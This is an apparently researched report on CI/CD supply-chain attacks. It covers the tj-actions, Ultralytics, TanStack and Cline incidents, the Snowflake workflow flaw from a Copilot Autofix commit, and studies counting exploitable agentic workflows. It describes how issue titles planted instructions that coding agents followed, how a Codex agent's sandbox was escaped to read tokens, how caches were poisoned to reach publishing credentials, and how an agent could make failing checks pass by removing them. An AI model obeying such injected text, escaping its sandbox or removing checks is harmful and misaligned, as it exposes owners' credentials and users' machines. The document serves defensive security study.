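Attackers have used the indirect route against public projects without any inside access. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, carries an alert dated March 1, 2026 about hackerbot-claw, an autonomous campaign that scanned public repositories for insecure workflows and exploited those it found. In the alert's example, a pull request to the Akri project added malicious commands to an existing script. According to the alert, the weaknesses the campaign looked for included privileged triggers such as pull_request_target and missing checks on who may start a workflow. These weaknesses let a stranger's version of a script run with the project's credentials.

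### From one build script to 23,000 repositories

The attack on tj-actions/changed-files in March 2025 combined the direct and indirect forms. Changed-files is an action (a packaged step that workflows in other repositories can reuse) that lists the files a change touches. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to Gil, Hahami and colleagues in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*. They traced the compromise through two other open-source projects: SpotBugs, which looks for errors in Java code, and reviewdog, which supplies actions for automated code review.

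| Date | What the attacker changed | What the resulting runs exposed |
|---|---|---|
| December 6, 2024 | A build script, in a pull request to a SpotBugs repository | A SpotBugs maintainer's personal access token |
| March 11, 2025 | A workflow file, on a new branch of the main SpotBugs repository | A reviewdog maintainer's personal access token |
| March 11, 2025 | The version tag of a reviewdog action | A token belonging to a tj-actions bot account |
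| By March 14, 2025 | The version tags of changed-files | Credentials from the pipelines of projects that used it |

The first boundary failed because the SpotBugs maintainer, who was having technical trouble with part of the pipeline in late November 2024, put a personal token into the workflow to get round it. That workflow used pull_request_target, so it ran strangers' pull requests with access to secrets. The attacker's pull request arrived eight days later. Much as in Hardy's story of the compiler, the maintainer had granted a privilege for a sensible local reason without tracing everyone who could use it.

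The attacker waited three months before using that token to invite a throwaway account into the main SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later, the account pushed a branch with a new workflow file, and the branch disappeared within a second. The push still started a run that collected all of the repository's secrets. Nobody had to merge the branch, and a maintainer who checked the branches afterwards would not have seen it. One of the secrets belonged to a person who also maintained reviewdog, which let the attacker move on to that project.

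From there the attack spread through tags. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag such as "version 1", and anyone with sufficient rights in the action's repository can move the tag to different code. The attacker moved reviewdog's tag. A workflow at tj-actions depended indirectly on reviewdog's action, so its next run executed the attacker's code and leaked the bot's token. The attacker then moved the tags of changed-files in the same way. Projects that referred to those tags now ran malicious code even though their own workflow files had not changed, so locking those files would not have protected them.

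The attacker also exploited trust in Renovate, a bot that proposes library updates, by putting its name on the malicious commit to changed-files and adding the commit to a genuine Renovate pull request. The repository merged the request automatically, as its owners had configured it to. A human reviewer might have questioned why a library update changed the action's main program.

Gil and colleagues found that the attacker first targeted the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and, less than two hours before the wider attack, obtained a token with write access to one of its public repositories. Coinbase said the attempt did not damage the project or any other Coinbase asset. In the wider attack, the code printed credentials from the runner's memory into the run's log, which other people can read if the repository is public.

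In *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the exposed material included access keys, GitHub tokens, publishing tokens for the npm package registry and private encryption keys. It told affected organisations to check every project that had used changed-files between March 12 and midday on March 15, and to replace any exposed secrets immediately. For the reviewdog action, the period to check was under two hours on March 11.

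The 23,000 repositories all used changed-files, but only those that ran it during the attack could have lost anything. The potential reach was larger. Gil and colleagues mapped the public projects that relied on the reviewdog action and counted 3,047 direct dependents and 159,986 at three further removes. Most of those projects' owners had probably never heard of reviewdog. An agent that adds or updates one action in a workflow takes on a similar chain of dependencies maintained by strangers, and neither the agent nor its reviewer is likely to check all of them.

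### Script injection

An outsider can sometimes get code to run in a pipeline without changing any file. Many workflows handle text that people type into GitHub, such as an issue title, a branch name or a comment. If a workflow pastes that text into a script, part of it may execute, which is called script injection.

A workflow's author can write a short script for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and leave a placeholder in it for the issue's title. GitHub fills in the placeholder before passing the script to the shell, so the shell receives the author's commands and the stranger's title as one piece of text. If the placeholder is inside quotation marks, a title that contains a matching quotation mark can close the quotation early, and the shell will treat whatever follows as commands.

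Prompt injection has the same structure, since a language model also receives instructions and data in a single stream. But a workflow can reliably prevent script injection by storing the title in an environment variable, a named value that the script refers to. The shell then reads the script separately from the title and, if the script handles the variable properly, treats the title as data, whatever punctuation it contains.

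Datadog Security Labs observes that most engineers carefully validate input in application code but often don't scrutinize workflows as closely. Part of the reason may be that a workflow looks like a settings file. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that hackerbot-claw had targeted one of its own open-source repositories, and says its existing controls stopped the attack.

Script injection works even when the workflow file comes from the default branch. The injected text can come from someone with no rights to the repository, and a branch name can be enough. MITRE ATT&CK includes crafted branch names in its account of the public form and cites the 2024 attack on the AI library Ultralytics.

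On April 24, 2026, attackers used script injection against elementary-data, a Python package. Trend Micro found that they had set off the project's own release pipeline, which built a malicious version, signed it and published it to the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python software. The genuine signature confirmed that the project's pipeline had produced the package, so a customer who checked it would have felt reassured.

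On October 29, 2026, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly of the security company Radware described a coordinated campaign that targeted public repositories through issues, pull requests and comments. They reported command injection, attempts to steal data from pipelines and evidence of execution. Such an attempt takes very little effort, because the attacker only has to post text and wait to see whether any workflow mishandles it.

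### The Copilot fix at Snowflake

In June 2026, a coding tool helped create one of these flaws in a repository belonging to the data company Snowflake. The repository holds software that connects .NET programs to Snowflake's service. Whenever anyone opened an issue there, a workflow passed the details to Jira, where Snowflake's engineers track their work. Each run had a Jira token for this purpose.

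The workflow originally handled titles safely, storing each one in an environment variable and using a dedicated tool to prepare the message for Jira. On June 18 a commit replaced this with a script that pasted the title in directly. The commit listed Copilot Autofix, GitHub's AI tool for suggesting code fixes, as a co-author. *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) attributes the flaw to the tool. A co-author credit doesn't by itself show who wrote which line, and Snowflake accepted the change in any case.

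The new version included a step to neutralise quotation marks in the title, but the step ran inside the script, after GitHub had already pasted the title in, so it came too late to work. Someone reading the change quickly may have thought it was safe unless they knew that GitHub inserts the title before the script runs.

A second apparent safeguard, a workflow condition meant to exclude one bot, also failed because it checked a property that exists only for pull requests. For issues, that property was always empty, so it never matched the bot's name and everyone passed. Even if the condition had worked, it would have excluded only that bot and let in every other GitHub user.

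Wiz, a security company, found the flaw with Red Agent, an automated AI tool that looks for weaknesses and tests whether they are real. The tool was working under Snowflake's vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites researchers to find and report flaws. Red Agent scanned Snowflake's public repositories and flagged the workflow. Its first attempt to exploit the flaw produced an error, so it worked out the cause, adjusted its approach and obtained the Jira token. The token belonged to a quality-assurance account that could read Snowflake's engineering projects, security compliance work and records of reported vulnerabilities.

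Wiz reported the problem on June 23, five days after the commit. Snowflake restored the safe version the same day and replaced the token, and its logs showed that nobody except Wiz had used the access. Wiz deleted the data it had seen. Nagli says that Red Agent did all this without human intervention, but the same account uses the words "we crafted" about the issue title, so it isn't entirely clear how much people did. Wiz also sells the technology, which gives it a reason to emphasise the tool's independence. The change to the workflow is public, so readers can check the flaw whether or not Red Agent acted alone.

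All three conditions held for a stranger. Opening an issue started the run, the issue's title influenced what the run executed, and the run had a token that the stranger lacked. Before June 18, the second condition did not hold because the title was only data.

Copilot Autofix wrote plausible code that gave everyone on GitHub authority over a Jira account, and no outsider had to steer it. The tool didn't trigger the run or use the token itself, so an audit of what it could reach would have missed the problem. Owners are advised to protect workflow files like this one, but a required review helps only if the reviewer recognises the flaw.

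One incident can't show whether AI tools introduce such flaws more often than people do. Programmers wrote workflows vulnerable to injection long before coding agents existed. Nagli recommends that AI-generated changes go through the same automated analysis and security review as human ones. Those checks would probably have caught this flaw, since Red Agent found it by scanning the workflow for a known pattern.

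### How often agents edit pipeline files

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) provides the best available count of agents' pipeline edits. It uses the October 2025 version of AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened in popular public GitHub repositories. Of 33,580 pull requests, 2,383 (about 7%) changed a pipeline configuration file. Of the changes to these files, 96.77% were to GitHub Actions files.

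The figure in the study's abstract is lower, with pipeline configuration making up 3.25% of agents' changes. But that percentage covers every YAML file, and many tools use YAML for settings. Only about a third of those files configured a pipeline, or 1.1% of the 711,923 file changes in the study. Whether agents edit pipelines "rarely" depends on whether one counts file changes or pull requests. A maintainer who receives fourteen pull requests from agents can expect about one of them to touch the pipeline.

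Maintainers merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed pipeline files and 71.80% of the others. Ghaleb also compared the outcomes of 99,930 completed runs:

| Agent | Merged, with a pipeline change | Merged, without one | Runs passed, with a pipeline change | Runs passed, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.0% | 82.9% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Devin | 63.4% | 52.5% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
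| Claude Code | 61.0% | 58.9% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| Cursor | 60.0% | 65.7% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Copilot | 58.7% | 40.9% | 74.8% | 68.8% |
| All five | 67.8% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 74.9% |

Overall, maintainers merged pipeline changes less often than other changes, by four percentage points, but they merged Copilot's and Devin's pipeline changes considerably more often than those agents' other work. Codex had the highest merge rates of the five agents and the lowest share of changes to YAML files, so it raises the average for pull requests without pipeline changes. The overall difference may be due as much to this mix of agents as to reviewers being warier of pipeline changes.

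Ghaleb concludes from the pass rates that agents' pipeline changes are as reliable as their regular code, and suggests that "most CI/CD changes may not need extra scrutiny". The conclusion is reasonable if reliability means that the run finishes successfully, but the suggestion doesn't follow for security. A workflow with an injection flaw runs normally until someone posts a title written to exploit it, so a change like the one at Snowflake could count as a success on both measures. A pass is also ambiguous when the change alters the pipeline itself, because an agent can make a failing run pass either by repairing the code or by removing the check that failed.

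The study mentions only in passing that its completed runs belonged to 31,048 pull requests, more than nine in ten of those in the dataset. This may be its most important figure for second-order execution, because it shows that some automation nearly always ran when an agent opened a pull request in these repositories. Most of those pull requests didn't change the pipeline files, so they could influence the run only through the code, tests, scripts and libraries they did change. Ghaleb's count of pipeline edits measures only direct influence, and nobody has published a comparable count for indirect influence.

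Reviewers can't be relied on to check riskier changes more carefully either. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* examined pull requests that change both a program and the systems that build or host it. In a later version of AIDev, agents' pull requests of this kind took a median of 13.13 hours longer to merge, more than tripling the total time. The longer wait could mean that the review was more careful or that the request sat unread.

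The study's data are inconsistent on whether agents' pull requests are more or less likely to be reviewed when they touch infrastructure. When people combined the two kinds of change, the share of their pull requests that received a review hardly changed, from 72.2% to 73.4%. For agents, it rose from 47.5% to 53.1% in AIDev but fell from 52.5% to 36.2% in another dataset, MOSAIC-3M. In both datasets, agents' combined changes received a review much less often than people's did.

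## How one run reaches a more privileged one

On GitHub's own machines, each job starts on a new virtual machine, which GitHub discards when the job ends. But runs also save things outside the machine, partly because building everything from scratch each time would be slow, and later runs use them. So even a run with no secrets may be able to do lasting harm, by influencing how a later run uses its better credentials. The shared store in the toy example linked runs this way, which raised the agent's permission count from five to seven.

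### What runs leave behind

A dependency cache holds files that took time to download or build, usually the outside libraries that a project needs. A run checks the cache first and downloads the libraries only if it finds no suitable entry. An artifact is a file, such as a finished program or a test report, that a run saves so that people or later jobs can download it. The log is the text that the steps print. A tool may also save a token to disk for later steps to use, and the token may stay there after the last step that needs it.

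| What remains | Who writes it | Who reads it | What the reader assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency cache | Any run with write access to the cache | Later runs on the same branch, or on any branch if the entry belongs to the default branch | The files are the libraries on the project's list |
| Artifact | A job, usually as a planned output | Later jobs and workflows, and people who download it | The file is what the build was supposed to produce, with nothing added |
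| Log | Every step that prints text | People with access to the repository, and agents that diagnose failed runs | The text describes what happened and contains no secrets |
| Credentials on disk | Tools that save a token for later steps | Any later program on the same machine with access to the file | Only the intended steps will use the token |

Logs and leftover credentials mainly leak a run's privileges to whoever reads them. The tj-actions attack, for example, made pipelines print their own credentials. GitHub hides known secrets in logs, but code in the workflow can still read a secret and print it in another form. According to Houwing, the GitHub Security Lab warned in 2021 that hiding secrets in logs doesn't really protect them.

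Credentials on disk are most dangerous on a self-hosted machine that an organisation reuses without wiping. On a machine that GitHub discards, only later steps in the same job can find them, unless something such as an artifact copies them elsewhere. For years, the standard checkout step saved the job token by default in a settings file alongside the code, so a workflow that uploaded its whole working folder as an artifact could upload the token too. Houwing reports that in 2024 Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found tokens in the artifacts of projects owned by Google, Microsoft and AWS.

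An outsider can also reach a privileged run through an artifact. Some owners test a stranger's code in one workflow, without privileges, and save the results as an artifact. A second workflow, which can write to the repository, then downloads the results and posts them as a comment. This works well as long as the second workflow treats the artifact purely as text. If it executes a file from the artifact or pastes part of the results into a script, the stranger can run code with the second workflow's privileges.

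A privileged run can, with some care, use an artifact without executing it. That is much harder with a cache of libraries, because a run restores libraries in order to execute their code.

### Why a read-only token didn't protect the cache

A read-only job token stops a run from changing the repository, but the cache is a separate service. trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write* explains that the caching step uses the cache service's own credentials. Any workflow could therefore read and write cache entries, even if its file never mentioned caching, which adnanthekhan's *Clinejection* says people often misunderstand. Until GitHub restricted this in June 2026, a run could change the cache even if an owner had removed all its secrets and write permissions.

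GitHub separates caches by branch. According to GitHub, a run searches its own branch's cache first and then the default branch's. A test run on an agent's branch therefore can't plant files for a release from main. A run on the default branch can affect other branches, because they all fall back on its cache. Runs that start when someone opens an issue or posts a comment use the default branch, as do those triggered by `pull_request_target`. This keeps outsiders from choosing the workflow file, but it also gives these runs the same cache as many release workflows.

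A run finds a cache entry by its key, a label that the workflow's author specifies. Authors often compute the key from the project's list of libraries, so any change to the list produces a new key. Cline, a maker of AI coding tools, did this in its nightly release workflow. A comment there correctly stated that the run would reuse the stored libraries only if the list matched exactly. But the key didn't depend on the stored files, and anyone can read the list in a public project, so a matching key doesn't prove that the files are genuine.

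GitHub advises owners to treat files restored from a cache as untrusted input. It also advises them never to keep secrets in a cache, because a pull request from a fork may be able to read it. A release workflow that strictly treated restored files as untrusted would gain little from caching libraries, because checking every file against a trusted source would use up much of the time the cache saved.

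The release run will happen anyway, and it holds the publishing key while executing what the first run left in the cache. An owner who checks only the first run will miss this risk, because that run has no privileges worth taking.

### From a research result to poisoned releases

According to Houwing, Adnan Khan showed in 2024 that a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could tamper with the cache and use it to attack a release workflow. Security researchers call this cache poisoning.

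Attackers used it against Ultralytics that December. According to Houwing, they used a malicious branch name to inject a script into the project's build, then tampered with the cache. The project's own release workflow restored the altered files and built two packages containing a cryptominer, a program that uses other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency. Someone reviewing the project's source code for those releases would not have found the harmful files, because they came from the cache.

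The attackers published two more packages without using the cache, by uploading them directly to the Python Package Index with a token that nobody had revoked. Once a poisoned run has exposed a credential, cleaning the cache is not enough. The maintainers also have to find and revoke every credential that the run could read.

In May 2026, attackers used the same route against TanStack, a group of open-source libraries for building web applications. *The TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a pull request from a fork whose code ran in a `pull_request_target` workflow and poisoned the cache. The release workflow loaded the altered entry eight hours later, and the attackers obtained genuine tokens for publishing to the npm registry. Two OpenAI employees' devices were among those affected, and OpenAI had to replace the digital signatures on all its applications.

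### The Cline case

Cline's main product is an open-source coding agent that developers install in editors such as VS Code. By February 2026, the company had announced five million installations. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers had added a workflow that gave each new issue to a separate agent running Anthropic's Claude, which analysed the issue and wrote a first response. *Clinejection* traces how a stranger could open an issue and, through this workflow, reach the credentials for publishing Cline.

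The first boundary governed who could start the agent, and Cline's workflow let anyone with a GitHub account do so by opening an issue. This was deliberate and hard to avoid, since an agent that only the project's staff could start would have been of little use for sorting reports from the public.

The second boundary separated the agent's instructions from the material it was handling. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. adnanthekhan tested this in a copy of the repository, and Claude followed the instructions planted in the title in every attempt. It installed a software package as instructed, and the package's code ran before Claude could inspect it. Claude could install the package because Cline had given it a command shell and file-editing tools, neither of which it needed to sort issues.

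So far the attacker had gained very little. Cline had restricted the run's job token, and the only secret directly exposed was the key to which Claude usage was billed. Someone reviewing the workflow's permissions might have seen only the risk of a larger bill.

The cache was the third boundary. A run can't overwrite an existing entry, and this run lacked permission to delete one. However, GitHub removes older entries when a repository's cache grows too large. It used to do this once a day, but on November 20, 2025, a month before Cline added the agent, it began doing so immediately. This weakened the boundary because a single run could now push out the genuine entries and store replacements under the same keys.

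Cline's nightly release used the cache, although its production release for editors didn't. Every night at about 2 a.m. UTC, a scheduled run restored the project's libraries from the cache and published a preview version. The issue-handling agent had no permission to start that run, but it didn't need any because the run started automatically.

Separ
ating nightly and production releases did not provide a fourth boundary. Anyone who stole Cline's nightly credentials could publish to all its users, not only to those who had chosen preview versions. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, a registry for similar editors, tie publishing tokens to the publisher and not to an individual extension, and Cline published both versions of its extension under the same identity. On npm, tokens can be specific to a package, but Cline used one package for both versions of its command-line tool.

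Cline later said that requiring a maintainer's approval for its production workflows had reduced the exposure. But someone with a publishing token could upload a package without running those workflows, and so without that approval.

### Eight days between the repair and the release

adnanthekhan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Three further attempts to reach the company, including a message to its chief executive, brought nothing beyond an automated ticket number. The researcher published the details on February 9. Cline acted the same day, removing the agent's workflows, taking the cache out of its publishing workflows and replacing credentials.

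The next day, an anonymous person emailed the researcher, claiming to have working credentials for Cline on npm and Open VSX. The researcher told Cline, which replied on February 11 that it had replaced every publishing credential and that the old ones no longer worked. Cline said it had also audited all releases from December 21 to February 9 and found none that it hadn't authorised.

The audit may well have been right about the releases, but it couldn't reveal a stolen token that no one had used yet. Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool.

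Cline told the researcher that the program itself was identical to the previous version. The only change was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the unauthorised one seven minutes later, about eight hours after it appeared. It also revoked the correct token. According to The Hacker News (2026), the incident didn't affect Cline's extensions for VS Code and JetBrains editors, which account for the "millions of developers" in the researcher's warning.

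Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for pipelines, counted roughly 4,000 downloads during the eight hours. Reports of that many installations come from this count. Downloads can outnumber affected machines, because an automated build may download a package many times in a morning and security companies routinely download new packages to scan them. Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which confirms that the package reached real computers but doesn't give a number.

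The attacker's route is less certain than many accounts suggest. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* is headlined "From Prompt Injection to Unauthorized npm Publish", which implies that investigators traced the whole attack. Cline's messages establish that someone used an exposed npm token that the company had failed to revoke. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, also attributes the release to an unauthorised party with a compromised token. Neither source explains how that party got the token.

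The researcher showed by experiment that the agent would follow a stranger's instructions. The researcher also found signs in Cline's public records that someone had poisoned its cache before the flaw became public. Several nightly runs from January 31 to February 3 failed in an unusual way that matched a known side effect of Cacheract, the researcher's published tool for demonstrating cache poisoning. One of the failed runs had also restored a cache entry that seemed to lack the expected libraries.

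The start of the chain is still unconfirmed. The researcher calls the issue-handling agent "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it, and writes that the person behind the February 17 release was "presumably" the one who had exploited the flaw. That level of confidence seems right, because the timing fits, the route was open and nobody has proposed a better explanation, but no published record shows that an issue steered the agent and that this token was then stolen.

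### The OpenAI Codex case

OpenAI had a similar agent in the public repository of Codex, its coding agent. The workflow passed the title and text of each new issue to Codex, which suggested labels such as "bug". Here too, anyone on GitHub could start the workflow. On November 11, 2026, the security company Depi published *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026), which describes a route from this workflow to the official Codex package on npm. Depi's monitoring platform had flagged the workflow, and some customers asked about the warning, convinced that it was a false alarm.

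The agent at OpenAI ran in a sandbox, a barrier that *Clinejection* doesn't describe at Cline. The sandbox limited the agent's access to the network, files and other processes, and its environment contained no secrets. But the program that manages the job on the runner still had the job token and the token for services such as the cache in its memory. Antipov (2026) reports in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, on the Russian news site SecurityLab, that Depi found the sandbox left open a local debugging channel to that program. This channel bypassed the sandbox's block on ordinary network connections and let the researchers read the tokens.

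This part of the case was a true sandbox escape, because the isolation failed. The remaining steps relied on automation working as designed. With the tokens, an attacker could create a poisoned cache entry for a more privileged build workflow, which would run the altered file during its tests. In the final stage, a maintainer who found and cleaned up a forged release would have triggered another workflow, which could authenticate to npm through OpenID Connect and publish a package without a stored password.

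Worty and Madder say the flaw "allowed us to gain control over the publishing pipeline" for the real package, and stress that it was not a test environment. They demonstrated less than that. According to Antipov, Depi ran commands and extracted the tokens in its own test setup, and there is no evidence that it published a malicious version of Codex. OpenAI's public configuration gave the agent a read-only sandbox, while Depi tested its escape with a setting that let the agent write to its working folder. So it isn't established that the escape would have worked at OpenAI.

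GitHub had restricted cache access in June 2026, and Antipov notes that the attack therefore depended on the particular workflow's permissions. It is also unclear whether Worty and Madder found the cache step before or after that change, since they say that they began working together six months before publication and that this was their first project.

The whole chain was not tested on OpenAI's live pipeline, with good reason, since a mistake could have reached the people who download Codex millions of times a month. As a result, there is direct evidence only for the first part of the chain, and it comes from a somewhat different setup. The later steps rest on a careful argument that the release was reachable.

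Depi reported the problem through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports for companies. OpenAI corrected the configuration and replaced the agent with a direct request to a model that has no tools for running commands. A stranger may still be able to get that model to choose the wrong label, but the model can't execute anything on the runner. OpenAI paid an initial reward of $1,000, and in mid-November it was still deciding the final amount. Antipov found no sign that anyone had tampered with the official package, and users didn't need to install a fix.

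| | Cline | OpenAI Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The title of an issue that anyone could open | The title or text of an issue that anyone could open |
| First run's privileges | A restricted job token and the key for using Claude | No secrets in the agent's sandbox, but job and cache tokens in the runner's memory |
| What carried over | Cached libraries that the nightly release restored | A cached file that a build workflow would have restored |
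| Final privileges | Tokens for publishing Cline to two extension marketplaces and npm | An identity that npm would accept for publishing Codex |
| Repair | Removed the agent, stopped using caches in publishing workflows and replaced the tokens, one of them only after the unauthorised release | Replaced the agent with a model that can't run commands |

After the February 17 release, Cline also switched its npm publishing to OpenID Connect, which OpenAI already used. This removes the weakness that allowed that release, because there is no longer a long-lived token that someone can forget to revoke. It doesn't protect against a poisoned release run, because the run is allowed to request a publishing credential and code executing inside it can do the same. The TanStack attackers obtained valid tokens this way.

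### GitHub's changes to cache access

Until the summer of 2026, GitHub gave every workflow run permission to write to the cache, whatever event started it. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), dated June 26, announced that a run now gets read-only access if it uses the default branch's cache and someone who isn't a collaborator on the repository could have triggered it. The notice lists `pull_request_target`, issue comments, and workflows that start after another workflow has processed a pull request from a fork. If such a run tries to save a cache entry, GitHub records a warning and lets the job continue.

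Under that rule, a run that starts when a stranger opens an issue can no longer write to the cache that a nightly release reads. This would now block the direct route at Cline, even if the agent followed every instruction in the issue title. It would also block the direct route from the `pull_request_target` run at TanStack. The rule is more reliable than asking each project to configure its agent well, because it doesn't depend on what the agent does.

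Pushes, scheduled runs and manually started workflows can still write to the default branch's cache, because otherwise other runs would have nothing to restore. Ordinary pull requests can write only to their own cache.

GitHub classifies a run by the event that started it, regardless of what the run later reads. If an agent goes through the day's new issues every night, its run starts on a schedule and counts as trusted, even though strangers wrote the text it processes. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* lists the general case, a trusted workflow that takes in outside input and writes to the cache, as one of the main remaining risks. Another is GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted edition, where the read-only restriction may be missing.

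In September 2026, GitHub added a cache-mode setting. Gooding (2026), in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, describes it as a way to give workflows only the cache access they need. An owner could use such a setting to limit the scheduled agent's cache access, but would first have to recognise that this access was a privilege. adnanthekhan recommends that release workflows with production publishing secrets not use a cache at all, because the integrity of the release matters more than a few minutes of build time.

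Owners who suspect that someone has already poisoned a cache have less evidence to work with. GitHub's audit log records the workflow run but not the cache write, according to trackr.live, so it can't show directly which run stored a particular entry. At Cline, failed clean-up steps in the nightly release suggested to the researcher that the cache had been poisoned, but they didn't identify the run that had poisoned it.

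## Agents inside pipelines that follow outsiders' text

Cline and OpenAI each put an agent inside a pipeline and let it read whatever strangers wrote in an issue. Many other projects have similar agentic workflows.

Suppose a stranger opens an issue to report that a photo-editing program crashes. GitHub starts a run, which downloads the project's code and gives the agent a prompt. The prompt combines the maintainers' instructions, such as to label the issue and reply to it, with the title and text the stranger wrote. The agent may search the code, look for duplicate reports, add a label and post an answer. It does all this with the run's job token, and the run also holds the key to the account billed for the model.

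A conventional labelling workflow runs the same steps whatever text an issue contains. Microsoft (2026) points out that GitHub designed its workflows for this kind of predictable automation, whereas an agent can treat natural language as an instruction. An outsider can therefore influence what a privileged run does just by describing a problem in an issue, even if the scripts have no flaws.

The writer may also be another AI agent. An agent allowed only to comment on issues could steer a second agent that can write to the repository, either by mistake or because somebody had steered the first one. An upper bound on the first agent's authority should therefore include the second agent's permissions.

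These workflows are common. *GitInject* reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. Each action starts its company's agent.

### Through the agent's tools or through its answer

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a stranger's text can cause harm in such a workflow. In one, which they call Prompt-to-Agent, the text steers the agent's use of its own tools. Cline's agent could run commands, so the text of an issue could influence which commands it ran.

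In the other path, Prompt-to-Script, the text shapes the model's answer, and an ordinary script later in the workflow uses that answer. This can happen even if the model has no tools.

OpenAI's issue-labelling workflow for Codex had both a path through the agent's tools and a path through its answer, because a separate job applied the labels the answer named. OpenAI later closed the path through the tools, but the path through the answer remains as long as a script acts on what the model returns.

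How much damage the second path allows depends on the script. If the script accepts only labels from a fixed list, a stranger can get the wrong label onto an issue. If it pastes the model's answer into its own commands, the answer may run as code, as an issue's title did at Snowflake. An owner who keeps strangers' titles out of every script could still let them in through a model's summary of the issue.

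### Counting the exposed workflows

To find out how common these paths are, Wang and colleagues built a scanner called TaintAWI. It marks text that an outsider controls, follows it through the workflow file into a prompt, and treats the model's answer as influenced by the outsider too. It reports a workflow if the text reaches an agent with tools, or if the answer reaches a script that can change something.

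They began with the packaged actions. Of the 1,033 they could analyse, 160 ran an agent, 572 used a language model in a more limited way and 301 did not use one. Only 21 had a setting that controls who may start the model, but these include Claude Code Action and Codex Action, two of the most widely used. Owners can turn the setting off.

They then scanned 13,392 workflows that used these actions, from 10,792 repositories:

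| Stage | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Used at least one of the actions | 13,392 |
| Had a path from an outsider's text to an agent's tools or a later script | 881 |
| Had no effective check on who could use that path, so the scanner flagged them | 519 |
| Exploitable, according to a manual review | 496 |
| Exploitable and previously unknown | 343 |

Reviewers judged whether each workflow was exploitable by reading it under a stated set of assumptions, not by attacking live projects. Some of these workflows might fail for an unrelated reason or lack the secret that would make an attack worthwhile. The consequences also vary. In 391 of the 496 cases, a stranger could change something on GitHub, though perhaps only a label or a comment, and in 307 the attack path reached a shell or another tool.

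The path through the model's answer was far more common, with 419 cases against 103 for the path through the agent's tools (26 workflows had both). The four existing scanners that the study tested found only 66 to 78 of the 496 cases, because they stopped following the text once it entered a prompt. The comparison favours TaintAWI, since the list of real cases came from its own findings. To check for cases it had missed, the researchers sampled 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised, and 13 were real. The true total is therefore somewhat higher than 496.

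The study lists confirmed cases and total use separately. Dividing one by the other shows how unevenly the problem is spread:

| Action | Workflows using it | Exploitable | Share | Can restrict who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Claude Code Base Action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| Codex | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

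The two actions that can check who started them have by far the lowest shares. Defaults probably explain much of this. Of the 881 workflows with a dangerous path, 335 were protected by a check in the action and only 56 by one that the workflow's author had written. But people also use these actions for different jobs. GitHub AI Inference, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, seems to be popular for summarising new issues. Of the 26 cases for which the study lists a maintainer's response, seven were in a file called summary.yml. This suggests that many owners copied one template, so a large part of the 393 may be the same mistake repeated.

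Another, less reassuring explanation for the low figure for Claude Code Action is that TaintAWI only follows text that the workflow puts into the prompt. It misses cases where the workflow gives the agent only the issue's number and the agent fetches the text itself. Wang and colleagues recommend this arrangement as safer, provided that the agent fetches the text with restricted commands. But in tests that Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd*, it was almost always possible to leak a privileged job token where an owner had let anyone start Claude Code Action, even if Claude had gathered the stranger's text with its own tools. The text reaches the model either way, so it's hard to see why the arrangement would help much on its own.

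The researchers prioritized reporting 187 of the 343 unknown cases, those in repositories that had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or a record of a successful run. The other 156 apparently had neither, so many of them may be abandoned experiments. For 102 of the 187, the repository had no private way to report a flaw, so the researchers first asked the maintainers to provide one. They formally reported the remaining 85. They received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases. Twelve of the 26 were in repositories with fewer than 20 stars, while Codex had about 75,000, a difference that a count of vulnerable workflows doesn't reflect.

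### Why another study counted 4,174

Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger figure the same month, May 2026. In *Comment and Control*, they judged 4,174 of 112,568 GitHub workflows to be hijackable. They call a workflow hijackable if an outsider's text enters the agent's prompt, credentials are within reach while the agent runs, and the agent has the means to obtain and disclose them.

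The share is 3.7% in both studies, but this is a coincidence. Wang and colleagues looked only at workflows that used particular AI actions. Fendley and colleagues started from 55,684 repositories with some activity in the previous year and describe no filter for AI, so most of their 112,568 workflows may have had no agent in them. If so, the share of agentic workflows they would call hijackable must be well above 3.7%, though they don't report it.

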